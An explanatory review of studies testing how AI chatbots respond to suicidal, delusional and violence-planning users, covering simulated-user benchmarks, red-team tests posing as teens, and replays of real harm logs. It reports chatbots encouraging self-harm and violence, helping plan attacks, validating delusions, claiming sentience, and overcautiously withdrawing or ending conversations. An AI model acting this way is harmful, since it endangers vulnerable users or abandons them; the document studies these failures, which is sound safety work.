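In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. In all but 5.5% of the conversations with a missing step, the model still pointed the user to some human help at some point. It therefore offered no human help in about 2% of the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis.

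The low score for de-escalation is more troubling, because calming a crisis is half of what Ajmani and colleagues count as a responsible intervention. One model in public use de-escalates about three-quarters of the time, so the others could presumably do better. Failing to state an AI's limits may be less concerning. Clinicians asked for such disclaimers, but nobody has shown that they make users in danger safer.

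Rein and colleagues also acknowledge having only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall sense of whether a reply was adequate. The rankings depend on reply length as well. A long reply has more chances to meet a criterion, but someone in acute distress may not read to the end of it.

### When the user turns down help

Chatbots now almost always tell users in crisis to call a crisis line. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbot's first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations. The simulated user refused every suggestion of outside help, and the rest of the conversation depended almost entirely on which chatbot was being tested.

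Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped suggesting outside help after the user's first refusal (it continued past an average of 0.01 refusals), while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten (9.94). Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. Nepal and colleagues tested five chatbots in two versions, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

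A model can stop recommending outside help and still respond to the danger. The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help after the user refused it, but they asked about the user's safety in almost every reply. Once the user changed the subject to medieval history, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept bringing up outside help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna also kept bringing up outside help, and it asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies at that stage.

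It isn't obvious which of these is best for the user. Repeating a helpline number to someone who has refused it eight times could drive them away, and such repetition frustrated one person surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues. But the chatbots that gave up soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This is kind to someone with no one else, but it also accepts the user's claim that nobody else can help, which a crisis counsellor would want to question.

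Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Asking about this seemed to increase the use of crisis services in the Koko experiment, and few other approaches have any evidence behind them.

### Longer conversations

Most of the worst cases in the news developed over weeks or months, while most tests last a few minutes. Studies suggest that replies get worse as a conversation continues, but it is hard to tell from them whether length is the cause.

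In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one, but the two sets contain different conversations, and the longer ones may simply be harder. Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to mark where a conversation went wrong, but the clinicians' labels for individual turns were too inconsistent to use. Testers also tried to draw out bad behaviour from one Gemini model in a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long. They recorded at least one violation, most often sycophancy, in 18 of the 20.

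In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a system called SIM-VAIL to track risk from turn to turn. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. An LLM judge scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk.

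Concerning behaviour rose gradually over the conversation, and most steeply with users with mania or psychosis. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that reducing one kind of risk could increase another. For example, a chatbot that becomes warmer to avoid seeming dismissive might also make users more dependent on it.

The rise over time may have occurred because the chatbot drifted into agreement or because the simulated user pushed harder. The simulated user's job was to probe the chatbot for failures and stop once it found one. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight turns and a maximum of ten, so they can show changes over minutes but not over months.

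Scores for single turns deserve some caution too, because clinicians in DistressBench agreed poorly on them. In the first version of SIM-VAIL, the clinician who checked the automated scores was one of the study's authors. The version in Nature Medicine, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes a validation study with a group of clinicians.

Hints of suicide may be scattered over a long conversation. Axios reports that other research has found leading chatbots improving at detecting overt suicidal intent but struggling with subtle cues over longer periods. For example, a passing remark about giving away a dog is more worrying if the user mentioned a bad month at work three weeks earlier. A test that opens with an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, as the audit by Nepal and colleagues does, doesn't measure whether the chatbot can make that connection.

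### Companion apps and the move from thoughts to plans

Companion apps did far worse than general assistants in a direct comparison, though testers pay more attention to general assistants. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. One was Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and the researchers tested three of these: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". They simulated six users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, at two stages, first with passive suicidal thoughts and then with an explicit plan.

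An LLM judge flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact and advancing the plan. The table shows how many conversations had at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
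| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did at least as badly as the bully, which is striking because someone in trouble is far more likely to choose a therapist. Among the general assistants, Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still gave harmful replies and ranked with the companion apps.

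A user with a plan should get a more protective reply than one with passive thoughts. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved when the persona had a plan. With GPT-5.5, the share of conversations with at least five flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. With Grok 4.3, it rose from 65% to 100%. Replika averaged 6 flags per conversation when the persona had passive thoughts and 18 when it had a plan. In 71% of the companion apps' conversations about a plan, the judge found the app glorifying or normalising suicide, moving the user closer to acting, or giving harmful information.

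The size of the gap makes it likely that companion apps are more dangerous, but the exact rates are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but that doesn't show whether the judge, GPT-5.4, applied them correctly. Liao and colleagues note that the judge may be more sensitive when the user is more explicit, which would inflate the increase from thoughts to plans. Even Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations, and without clinicians' ratings of the same replies, it's hard to say how many of those flags a human would endorse. All six personas come from Singapore, and their mix of languages may have confused some of the models.

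### Delusions

Weilnhammer and colleagues illustrate the danger of validation with a user who believes that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot treats the belief as reasonable, the user feels understood and offers a more elaborate version, and the chatbot agrees with that too. Read alone, each reply might seem empathetic rather than alarming. In SIM-VAIL, chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania.

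The man who thinks his neighbour is poisoning him could get the same treatment. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, researchers told the models to challenge the user, but nobody did so in Transluce's test, so its results give a better idea of how often a chatbot goes along with a delusion by default.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tests how models respond to a more gradual decline. In late 2025, researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, each representing one day in the life of a man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His questions about technology grow increasingly suspicious, and by the end he is having psychotic thoughts. A clinical psychologist on the team checked the script, which draws on a standard psychological account of psychosis and on documented episodes associated with AI.

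Every model receives the same fixed messages, so differences between the replies must come from the models or from chance. But the man also gets worse whatever the chatbot tells him. Even if a model's reply on day 4 would have persuaded a real person to sleep and see a doctor, the model still receives the message for day 30. The test can therefore show whether a model goes along with a delusion as it grows, but not whether a better early reply would have prevented it.

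### Caution that turns into withdrawal

A company can reduce harmful replies by training its chatbot to say less as the danger rises, and tests that reward refusal will score this as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the 30-day conversation when the last message arrived, so it didn't reinforce the man's delusion that day. But it also left a psychotic, isolated man with nobody to talk to when he was most unwell.

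The effect on suicidal users could be worse. Someone might mention feeling low and get a thoughtful reply, then mention wanting to die and get two stiff sentences and a phone number. Having learned that honesty ends the conversation, they may be less willing to be honest with a doctor or a friend. Rein and colleagues cite earlier work to support the view that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. They give a model no credit for falling silent because they don't consider silence a safe default for a user in crisis.

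Overly cautious chatbots can use too much safety language as well as engage too little in conversation. VERA-MH marks down chatbots that flag risk where there is none or repeat safety questions without a reason. Nepal and colleagues mention recent arguments that safety training makes chatbots less helpful because they insert crisis resources where they don't belong. A person who gets a suicide hotline number every time they complain about work will probably stop reading it.

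None of these tests measures whether a chatbot's withdrawal discourages people from seeking help, because a simulated user can't go on to see a doctor or decide against it. Finding out would take a trial in which real people receive either a brief, cautious reply or a longer, engaged one and later report what they did.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

These tests are less informative if the simulated users' messages are unrealistic. The clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health concerns, but only 3 for how they communicated. Some raters said the simulated users repeated themselves. Spring Health has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which appears to help.

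More seriously, the personas often didn't behave as instructed. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and most mismatches made the user seem safer than intended. Ratings of openness matched only 37% of the time. Chatbots are most likely to miss the risk in users who say little about their suicidal thoughts, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the poor match on openness makes the test worse at representing these users.

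Simulated patients can also be too similar to one another, a problem that a clinician reading one transcript at a time could easily overlook. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared the answers of 17 language models, which filled in mental health questionnaires as patients, with those of real people who had the same total score. Two real people with the same total differed 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients did.

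The models played patients who had nearly every symptom at a middling level. On the first eight questions of the PHQ-9 depression scale, at least 99% of the simulated patients with high scores reported every symptom, compared with between 47% and 62% of comparable real people. Students who pretended, for money, to have been injured gave more lifelike answers than the models. They chose "not at all" 0.9 times as often as students who really had been injured, while every model chose it less than 0.4 times as often.

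The researchers found the same pattern in simulated clinical interviews, which are conversations rather than questionnaires. A chatbot test with a hundred simulated users may therefore include only a handful of distinct people. It is unlikely to include a cheerful father who sleeps well and goes to work but has decided to die.

The researchers recovered half to two-thirds of the missing variation when they gave a model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words. *SimAI* (2026) bases its simulated patients on published case reports, and Transluce used anonymised patterns from users' conversations, supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic. Replay tests use real people's messages, but those people were answering a different reply from the one being tested.

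### What the scores leave out

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user can't be dissuaded, because no real person is at risk. In DistressBench and the audit by Nepal and colleagues, people wrote the user's lines in advance. When a language model plays the user, it can write that it feels calmer and will call its sister, but this is only the model's prediction of how such conversations go.

The scores therefore depend on clinicians' beliefs about what a good reply contains, and some of those beliefs have little evidence behind them. For example, VERA-MH treats leaving out a 24-hour crisis service as potentially harmful, although most people who see a crisis line number don't call it. A company could raise its score considerably by adding crisis numbers and disclaimers without preventing any deaths.

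The tests provide stronger evidence about bad replies. No trial is needed to establish that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal teenager to go ahead, and a test with a simulated teenager is enough to show that a chatbot will do so. A low rate of such replies is less informative, because the simulated users may not have said what would have triggered one.

Nepal et al. and Rein et al. tested models through developer interfaces, while Liao et al. used the public apps. Transluce had special access to compare the two, and found that the apps weren't generally safer than the developer interfaces, apart from their banners displaying crisis resources. If that holds more widely, tests through developer interfaces are a reasonable guide to how general assistants behave, but they can't replace tests of companion apps, whose characters and design may account for much of the harm.

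Results also go out of date quickly. The VERA-MH validation study included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from its app. Six of the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested came out during the month-long study. Newer versions usually encourage suicide and delusions less, but they also gave up sooner on connecting the user with another person. A company's good result on one test therefore doesn't guarantee that its next model will do well on another.

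## Tests in which researchers posed as people planning violence

The best-known test in which researchers posed as people planning violence is *Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published in March 2026. In November and December 2025, their researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help an attacker might want. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in roughly 75% of replies and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

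The researchers posed as two boys, Daniel in the United States and Liam in Europe, and asked four questions per conversation. According to CNN's article, quoted on a forum by highplainsdem (2026) in *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*, the boy first asked something that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past acts of violence, a target, and finally weapons. Hart (2026), in *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study*, counts 18 scenarios, nine set in the US and nine in Ireland, including school attacks, assassinations and bombings. The researchers tried each scenario twice on every chatbot. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports 720 replies in total, or 72 per chatbot, which would match the number of trials if the researchers scored only the answers to the last two questions.

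### Help, refusal and discouragement

CCDH reported separately how often chatbots gave practical help, refused it, discouraged the attack or urged the boy on. The table draws on the report's key findings, as copied in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, except for ChatGPT's rate of assistance, which comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. The "at most" figures assume that no reply counted as both help and refusal. The chatbots helped the US accounts 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time, so a few replies were neither.

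| Chatbot | Helped | Refused | Discouraged | Urged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | Not reliably | No |
| Meta AI | 97% | At most 3% | Not reliably | No |
| ChatGPT | 61% | At most 39% | Occasionally | No |
| Character.AI | More than half | Less than half | Not reliably | 7 cases |
| Snapchat's My AI | At most 46% | 54% | Not reliably | No |
| Claude | At most 32% | 68% | 76% | No |

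My AI's ranking depends on whether a study measures refusals or discouragement. It often refused to help, and did so more than any other chatbot except Claude. But CCDH found that only Claude discouraged attackers consistently, and named only ChatGPT and DeepSeek as doing so occasionally. My AI therefore probably ranks below ChatGPT on discouragement, even though ChatGPT gave practical help in most of its replies.

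The 12% average for discouragement also depends heavily on Claude, whose 76% accounts for more than half of it. The other nine chatbots discouraged violence in only about 5% of their replies. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every first reply to a suicidal user contained a referral. The comparison is rough because those users stated their suicidal thoughts openly, while the boys only hinted at their plans, and because the audit used newer models. Still, the gap is so wide that companies have probably put much more work into how chatbots respond to suicidal users.

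Claude discouraged the boys more often than it refused them. This is possible because a chatbot can plead with a user not to hurt anyone and then answer the question anyway. The percentages correspond to 55 discouraging replies and 49 refusals out of 72, so at least six of Claude's replies discouraged the attack without refusing to help. CNN found the same pattern across whole conversations with other chatbots. Several expressed concern and recommended mental health support, then gave information about targets or weapons within the same short exchange.

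Leaving out the refusal matters less when the boy wants something he can find in seconds, such as the address of a public building. In that case, an argument against the attack is the only part of the reply that might make a difference.

Chatbots sometimes noticed the danger without giving either response. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles. Character.AI supplied the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the user was "planning a little raid". In conversations about suicide, Rein and colleagues similarly found that chatbots could recognise a crisis but fail to act on it.

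Open encouragement was much rarer than assistance, as it was in Transluce's tests with suicidal users. Hart explains that only Character.AI urged violence, although the article's headline uses "encouraged" for chatbots in general. In six of the seven cases, Character.AI also helped with the plan. The researchers tested it as Gojo Satoru, a character from the series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, and other characters might have answered differently. But Liao and colleagues found high rates of harmful replies to suicidal users from all three Character.AI characters they tested, so the choice of character probably isn't the whole explanation.

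### How clear the plan was

In the example Gizmodo prints, the boy never says he is going to attack anyone. He expresses a grievance, shows an interest in past attackers, and asks for two pieces of information. Any one of these four might have an innocent explanation, but together they would alarm most adults, especially from a 13-year-old asking where to get a weapon. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers also wrote in cues such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels (men who blame women for their lack of a sex life).

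The test therefore measures whether a chatbot connects what a user has asked over several messages. Claude did this in a refusal that Gizmodo quotes, listing the boy's earlier questions, telling him that the pattern raised serious concerns about his intentions, and giving him crisis resources. A chatbot would need to make the same kind of connection for the man who believes his neighbour is poisoning him, because asking what time someone gets home seems harmless without what he wrote about revenge.

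All 18 scenarios involved a would-be attacker, so the study can't show how often a chatbot would wrongly treat an innocent user as a threat. A chatbot that refused every question about schools, politicians or knives would have got a perfect score for refusal, even though it would have failed to help a bullied boy frightened by a shooting in the news or a student writing an essay about political violence. A fairer test would include similar-sounding conversations with no violent purpose and score the chatbot on both groups.

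The conversations were also very short. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, wrote that a user can go from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes". Some attackers take much longer. Security Management mentions one who used a chatbot for months. Four questions can't show whether a chatbot would become more suspicious or more accommodating over that time.

### What counted as assistance

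Kaun's (2026) slides on CCDH's research list three kinds of information that CCDH treated as actionable: where to buy weapons near a particular place, which weapons are best for mass harm, and maps or layouts of schools and political offices. These differ greatly in how much they add to what an attacker could already do. A school may publish its own map, and shops usually advertise their locations. Advice on which weapon would hurt the most people is worse, because it compares the options and fits them to the user's purpose.

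Google objected on these grounds, telling the news agency AFP that an internal review of a newer Gemini model had found no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web offers, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). If a boy would have found the same map through a search engine, the chatbot's reply didn't make him more capable of an attack. CCDH's 75% figure doesn't measure how much more capable the chatbots made anyone.

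The objection doesn't excuse the replies, though. Unlike a search engine answering separate queries, the chatbot had just read the boy's grievance and his questions about earlier attacks. A librarian who had heard all this would probably not fetch the map, even if it was on an open shelf. A cheerful answer may also suggest to the boy that his plan is acceptable. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which gives no practical help but makes the request seem normal.

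A single rate of assistance combines all these replies. Researchers could make the rate more informative by grading each reply for how hard the information is to find elsewhere and how much it would help with an attack. The graders would also need to not know which chatbot wrote each reply, as with the clinicians in the validation of VERA-MH. Deciding whether a reply is "actionable" takes judgement, and a rater who expects Claude to do well may grade its replies more leniently.

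### The size of the study and CCDH's role

Gizmodo calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 replies per chatbot, only the large differences are clearly more than chance. If the replies were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates would be about 57% to 78% for Claude and 43% to 65% for My AI. Claude's lead of 14 percentage points over My AI could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over Perplexity could not. The true uncertainty is larger because the replies aren't independent, since two come from each conversation and each scenario appears twice.

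The study's most quoted result, that eight in ten chatbots help plan attacks, is less robust than the rates for each chatbot. It counts every chatbot that helped in more than half of its replies, so ChatGPT at 61% counts the same as Perplexity at 100%. My AI helped in slightly less than half. Repeating the test could easily produce seven in ten or nine in ten, even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

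CCDH has a stake in how people read these numbers. Kaun's slides call for the European Union to apply its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to all chatbots. CCDH's petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, cites the study and asks readers to demand that companies put public safety first. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and CNN took part in the testing, but it is a reason to look at the rates rather than the slogans. The slides also state that plans like these "often translate to real-world violence" and cite two attacks, in Canada and Finland. Two attacks can show that this happens, but supporting "often" would require knowing how many users make such plans and never act on them.

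The group's position also affects what it asks of companies. Ahmed wrote that the boys' requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". But Claude, the chatbot CCDH praises most, discouraged the boys as well as refusing, and often gave them crisis resources. A company that trained its chatbot only to refuse could end up with one like My AI.

### What the companies say has changed

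Meta told AFP that it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and OpenAI and Google said they had introduced new models. Google added that its newer model had responded appropriately to "the vast majority of prompts", but none of the companies gave an exact rate in these replies. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said that conversations with its characters are fictional, though a 13-year-old with a real grievance could still take the advice seriously.

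According to Kaun's slides, CCDH tested GPT-5 after OpenAI announced a new approach to safety, using prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. It found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 43% for an earlier model. Transluce's much larger tests found that newer models generally behaved better with suicidal users, so CCDH's result may reflect the particular models or prompts it used. Neither finding shows whether chatbots now respond better to someone planning an attack.

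Hart reports that the researchers questioned how Claude would do today, because its maker, Anthropic, had rolled back a longstanding safety pledge after the tests. That is a good reason to retest Claude too, but the policy change doesn't by itself show that the chatbot has become more willing to help.

CCDH was still citing the finding that eight in ten chatbots helped plan violent attacks when Ahmed testified before the New York City Council in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). By then the tests were about ten months old, and several companies had changed their chatbots.

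Besides improving a chatbot's replies, a company can suspend an account or alert the police, but tests that score replies don't measure either action. OpenAI's decision not to contact the police about the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack has made this a pressing issue.

### Later tests in 2026

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 and got detailed plans for deadly attacks in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Its investigators were trying to defeat the safeguards, while CCDH's testers, posing as boys, simply asked, so the two results can't be combined into a trend. A chatbot might reliably refuse an angry teenager and still help a skilled, patient adult. The office's test also measured whether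 chatbots would assist testers who were determined to get a plan, so it can't show whether a chatbot would have talked a real person out of an attack.

*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalisation. The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack in which a terrorist murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand. Its benchmark covers an earlier stage, when someone brings a chatbot a grievance but has not yet chosen a target or a weapon.

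*Killer Apps* gives little attention to the start of the conversation, when a chatbot probably has its best chance of changing someone's mind. The boy reveals his grievance in his first question, but the published rates appear to cover only the replies to his last two. A chatbot that doesn't object until he asks about weapons has little time left to ask who is bullying him or to dispute what he believes about Jews. The experiment on antisemitic conspiracy beliefs suggests that arguments can weaken such views, though nobody knows whether they would work on someone planning an attack.

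## Real transcripts and company data

Transcripts of real conversations show how chatbots respond to people who may be in real danger, unlike tests with simulated users. But these transcripts are private, and companies hold nearly all of them. The public evidence comes from users who have shared their own logs and from companies that analyse conversations themselves and publish the totals.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

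Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose relatives did. Some answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, and nearly a third of the messages come from one person's log. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

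After reading logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for things users and chatbots wrote. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. Two researchers checked every message Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 for violence. They didn't search the remaining messages by hand for ones Gemini had missed.

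The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way, apparently at any point in the next three messages.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The rows overlap because a chatbot can both acknowledge a feeling and discourage the plan. Discouraging self-harm includes referring the user to outside help, and the last row combines encouragement with assistance. The paper gives 17% for encouraging violence in one passage but a third in its introduction, and the summary that Moore and colleagues published online gives 33.3%.

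The chatbots discouraged suicide and self-harm more than three times as often as violence. That fits CCDH's tests, in which chatbots discouraged violence in only 12% of replies. But the violent thoughts in these logs could also be part of a fantasy that the chatbot had helped to build. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

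These percentages may be based on very few people. The team later selected excerpts in which a chatbot facilitated violence, and these came from only four users. A single user whose chatbot repeatedly encouraged him could account for much of the 33.3%.

### What a sample chosen for harm can show

The logs show that chatbots have encouraged self-harm and violence in conversations with real users, some of whom were in serious danger. Tests with simulated users cannot establish whether this has happened.

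The logs also show how some harmful plans developed. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had historic or cosmic importance. All 19 users treated it as a person, and a recurring fear was that a company would erase "their" chatbot. From reading the logs, Moore and colleagues think this fear fed delusions about AI developers. The belief behind a violent plan was then partly about the chatbot itself, which makes the chatbot's claims to be sentient, found in 21.2% of its messages, more dangerous.

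Other results are harder to interpret. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Affection may keep people talking, or people may become more affectionate when they have settled in for a long talk. The researchers classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their definition includes restating what the user has said, which a good counsellor also does.

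People gave the researchers these logs because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't show how often chatbots encourage harm. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, and that it encourages 20 of them. Half of those 20 later feel harmed and share their logs, and so do 2% of the other 980. The researchers then have about 30 logs, and the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of them, although the true rate is 2%. This invented example shows that a rate of 33.3% in such a sample is compatible with a very low rate among all users.

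The sample also leaves out people a chatbot has helped, since someone whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide has no reason to join a support group for people harmed by AI. Without a comparison group, the logs can't show whether the 19 users would have become delusional anyway. Moore and colleagues also had no official diagnoses or records of the users' mental health to compare with the logs.

### Replaying the logs with other models

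In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned logs from 18 users into a replay test, to see how other models would have answered the same people. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages and removed identifying details.
2. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm, they chose up to 50 excerpts in which the original chatbot had clearly shown that behaviour. For the behaviours concerning harm, the user also had to have expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. This produced 589 different excerpts, some of which they used for more than one behaviour.
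3. The model under test receives an excerpt up to the first user message and writes a reply. It then receives the excerpt up to the second user message, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own, and writes another. This continues to the end of the excerpt.
4. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, rates each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. A rating at or above a fixed cutoff counts as showing the behaviour.

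A model's score for behaviour *a* is

$$\text{Score}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\sum_{m=1}^{M_e} x_{a,e,m}, \qquad N = \sum_{e} M_e$$

Here *x* is 1 if the reply to user message *m* in excerpt *e* reached the cutoff and 0 if it didn't, *M* is the number of user messages in an excerpt, and *N* is the total across all excerpts. So the score is the share of all replies that showed the behaviour. If a model discourages self-harm in seven of ten replies in one excerpt and in one of six in another, its score is 8/16, or 50%.

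The formula for discouraging harm counts every reply in the excerpt, including replies to messages in which the user has moved on to something else, so a perfect score wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Counting those replies is probably one reason the original chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 28.0% of replies here, when they did so after 56.4% of suicidal messages in the earlier study.

The researchers tested 16 models. The table shows the results for some of them, as percentages of replies.

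| Model | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence | Facilitated self-harm | Facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 28.0 | 19.1 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 30.0 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 20.6 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

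For self-harm and violence together, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts and 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model. The share of replies that facilitated harm ranged from zero for two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for Grok 4.20.

Qwen3.5-9B almost never facilitated harm, so a company that counted only harmful replies would rate it among the safest models in the test, even though it also almost never discouraged harm.

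All 16 models discouraged violence less often than self-harm. They were all replying to the same conversations, so the original chatbot's faults can't fully explain the difference. But the excerpts about violence differ from those about self-harm, and discouraging violence may have been relevant to fewer of the messages in them.

Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in about half of their replies. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in 32.3%, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering made no clear difference. The larger Qwen model often used its written reasoning to justify a harmful reply by treating the conversation as roleplay or creative writing. Transluce found a similar weakness in models that wrote fiction about suicide for users whose own lives resembled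 the story.

### The effect of a longer history

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that preceded each excerpt. With 350 additional messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. This is better evidence that conversation length matters than the tests with simulated users, because those mostly compare different conversations, or early and late stages of the same one.

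The comparison is still imperfect. Only excerpts from late in long conversations have 350 messages before them, while the 30.0% figure covers all the excerpts. People who talk to a chatbot for that long may also write messages that are harder to answer well.

The rise could come from the model copying what the earlier chatbot did. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the behaviour being measured. Each additional 100 messages still reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on the rate at which it facilitated harm.

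Some of these users had conversations far longer than 350 messages, the longest being 5,067. Nobody knows whether the decline continues that far.

### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

Most of the excerpts came from conversations with GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on them again, it behaved much better than the original transcripts suggest.

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again |
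|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Claiming a romantic or other close bond | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0% | about 22% |

Much of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A chatbot's replies vary by chance, even when it receives the same conversation twice. If a model endorses a user's delusion in half of its replies, at random, about one in 18 excerpts with ten replies will contain eight or more endorsements. If researchers choose only those excerpts, the model will appear to endorse delusions in 82% of its replies. When they run the same model again, the rate will fall back to 50%.

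The last row of the table also fits this explanation. The researchers chose those excerpts because the original chatbot discouraged harm in them, so regression to the mean would make GPT-4o discourage harm less often the second time. Its overall rate did fall slightly. It discouraged violence less often, but its rate of discouraging self-harm rose by 2 points.

Chance may not be the only reason. Moore and colleagues point out that the replay lacks things the original chatbot may have had, such as ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of the user's other conversations. OpenAI also released several versions of GPT-4o, and for about a quarter of the original conversations, the researchers don't know which model wrote the chatbot's replies. If memory of other conversations made the original chatbot worse, testing without it makes today's chatbots look safer than they are in the app.

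Either way, a model that beats the original transcripts hasn't necessarily improved on GPT-4o, so the second run is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm 41.4 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did in that run (95% interval 25.1 to 54.1), so it is clearly better at this. It facilitated harm 6.2 points less often, but the interval runs from 0 to 15.2.

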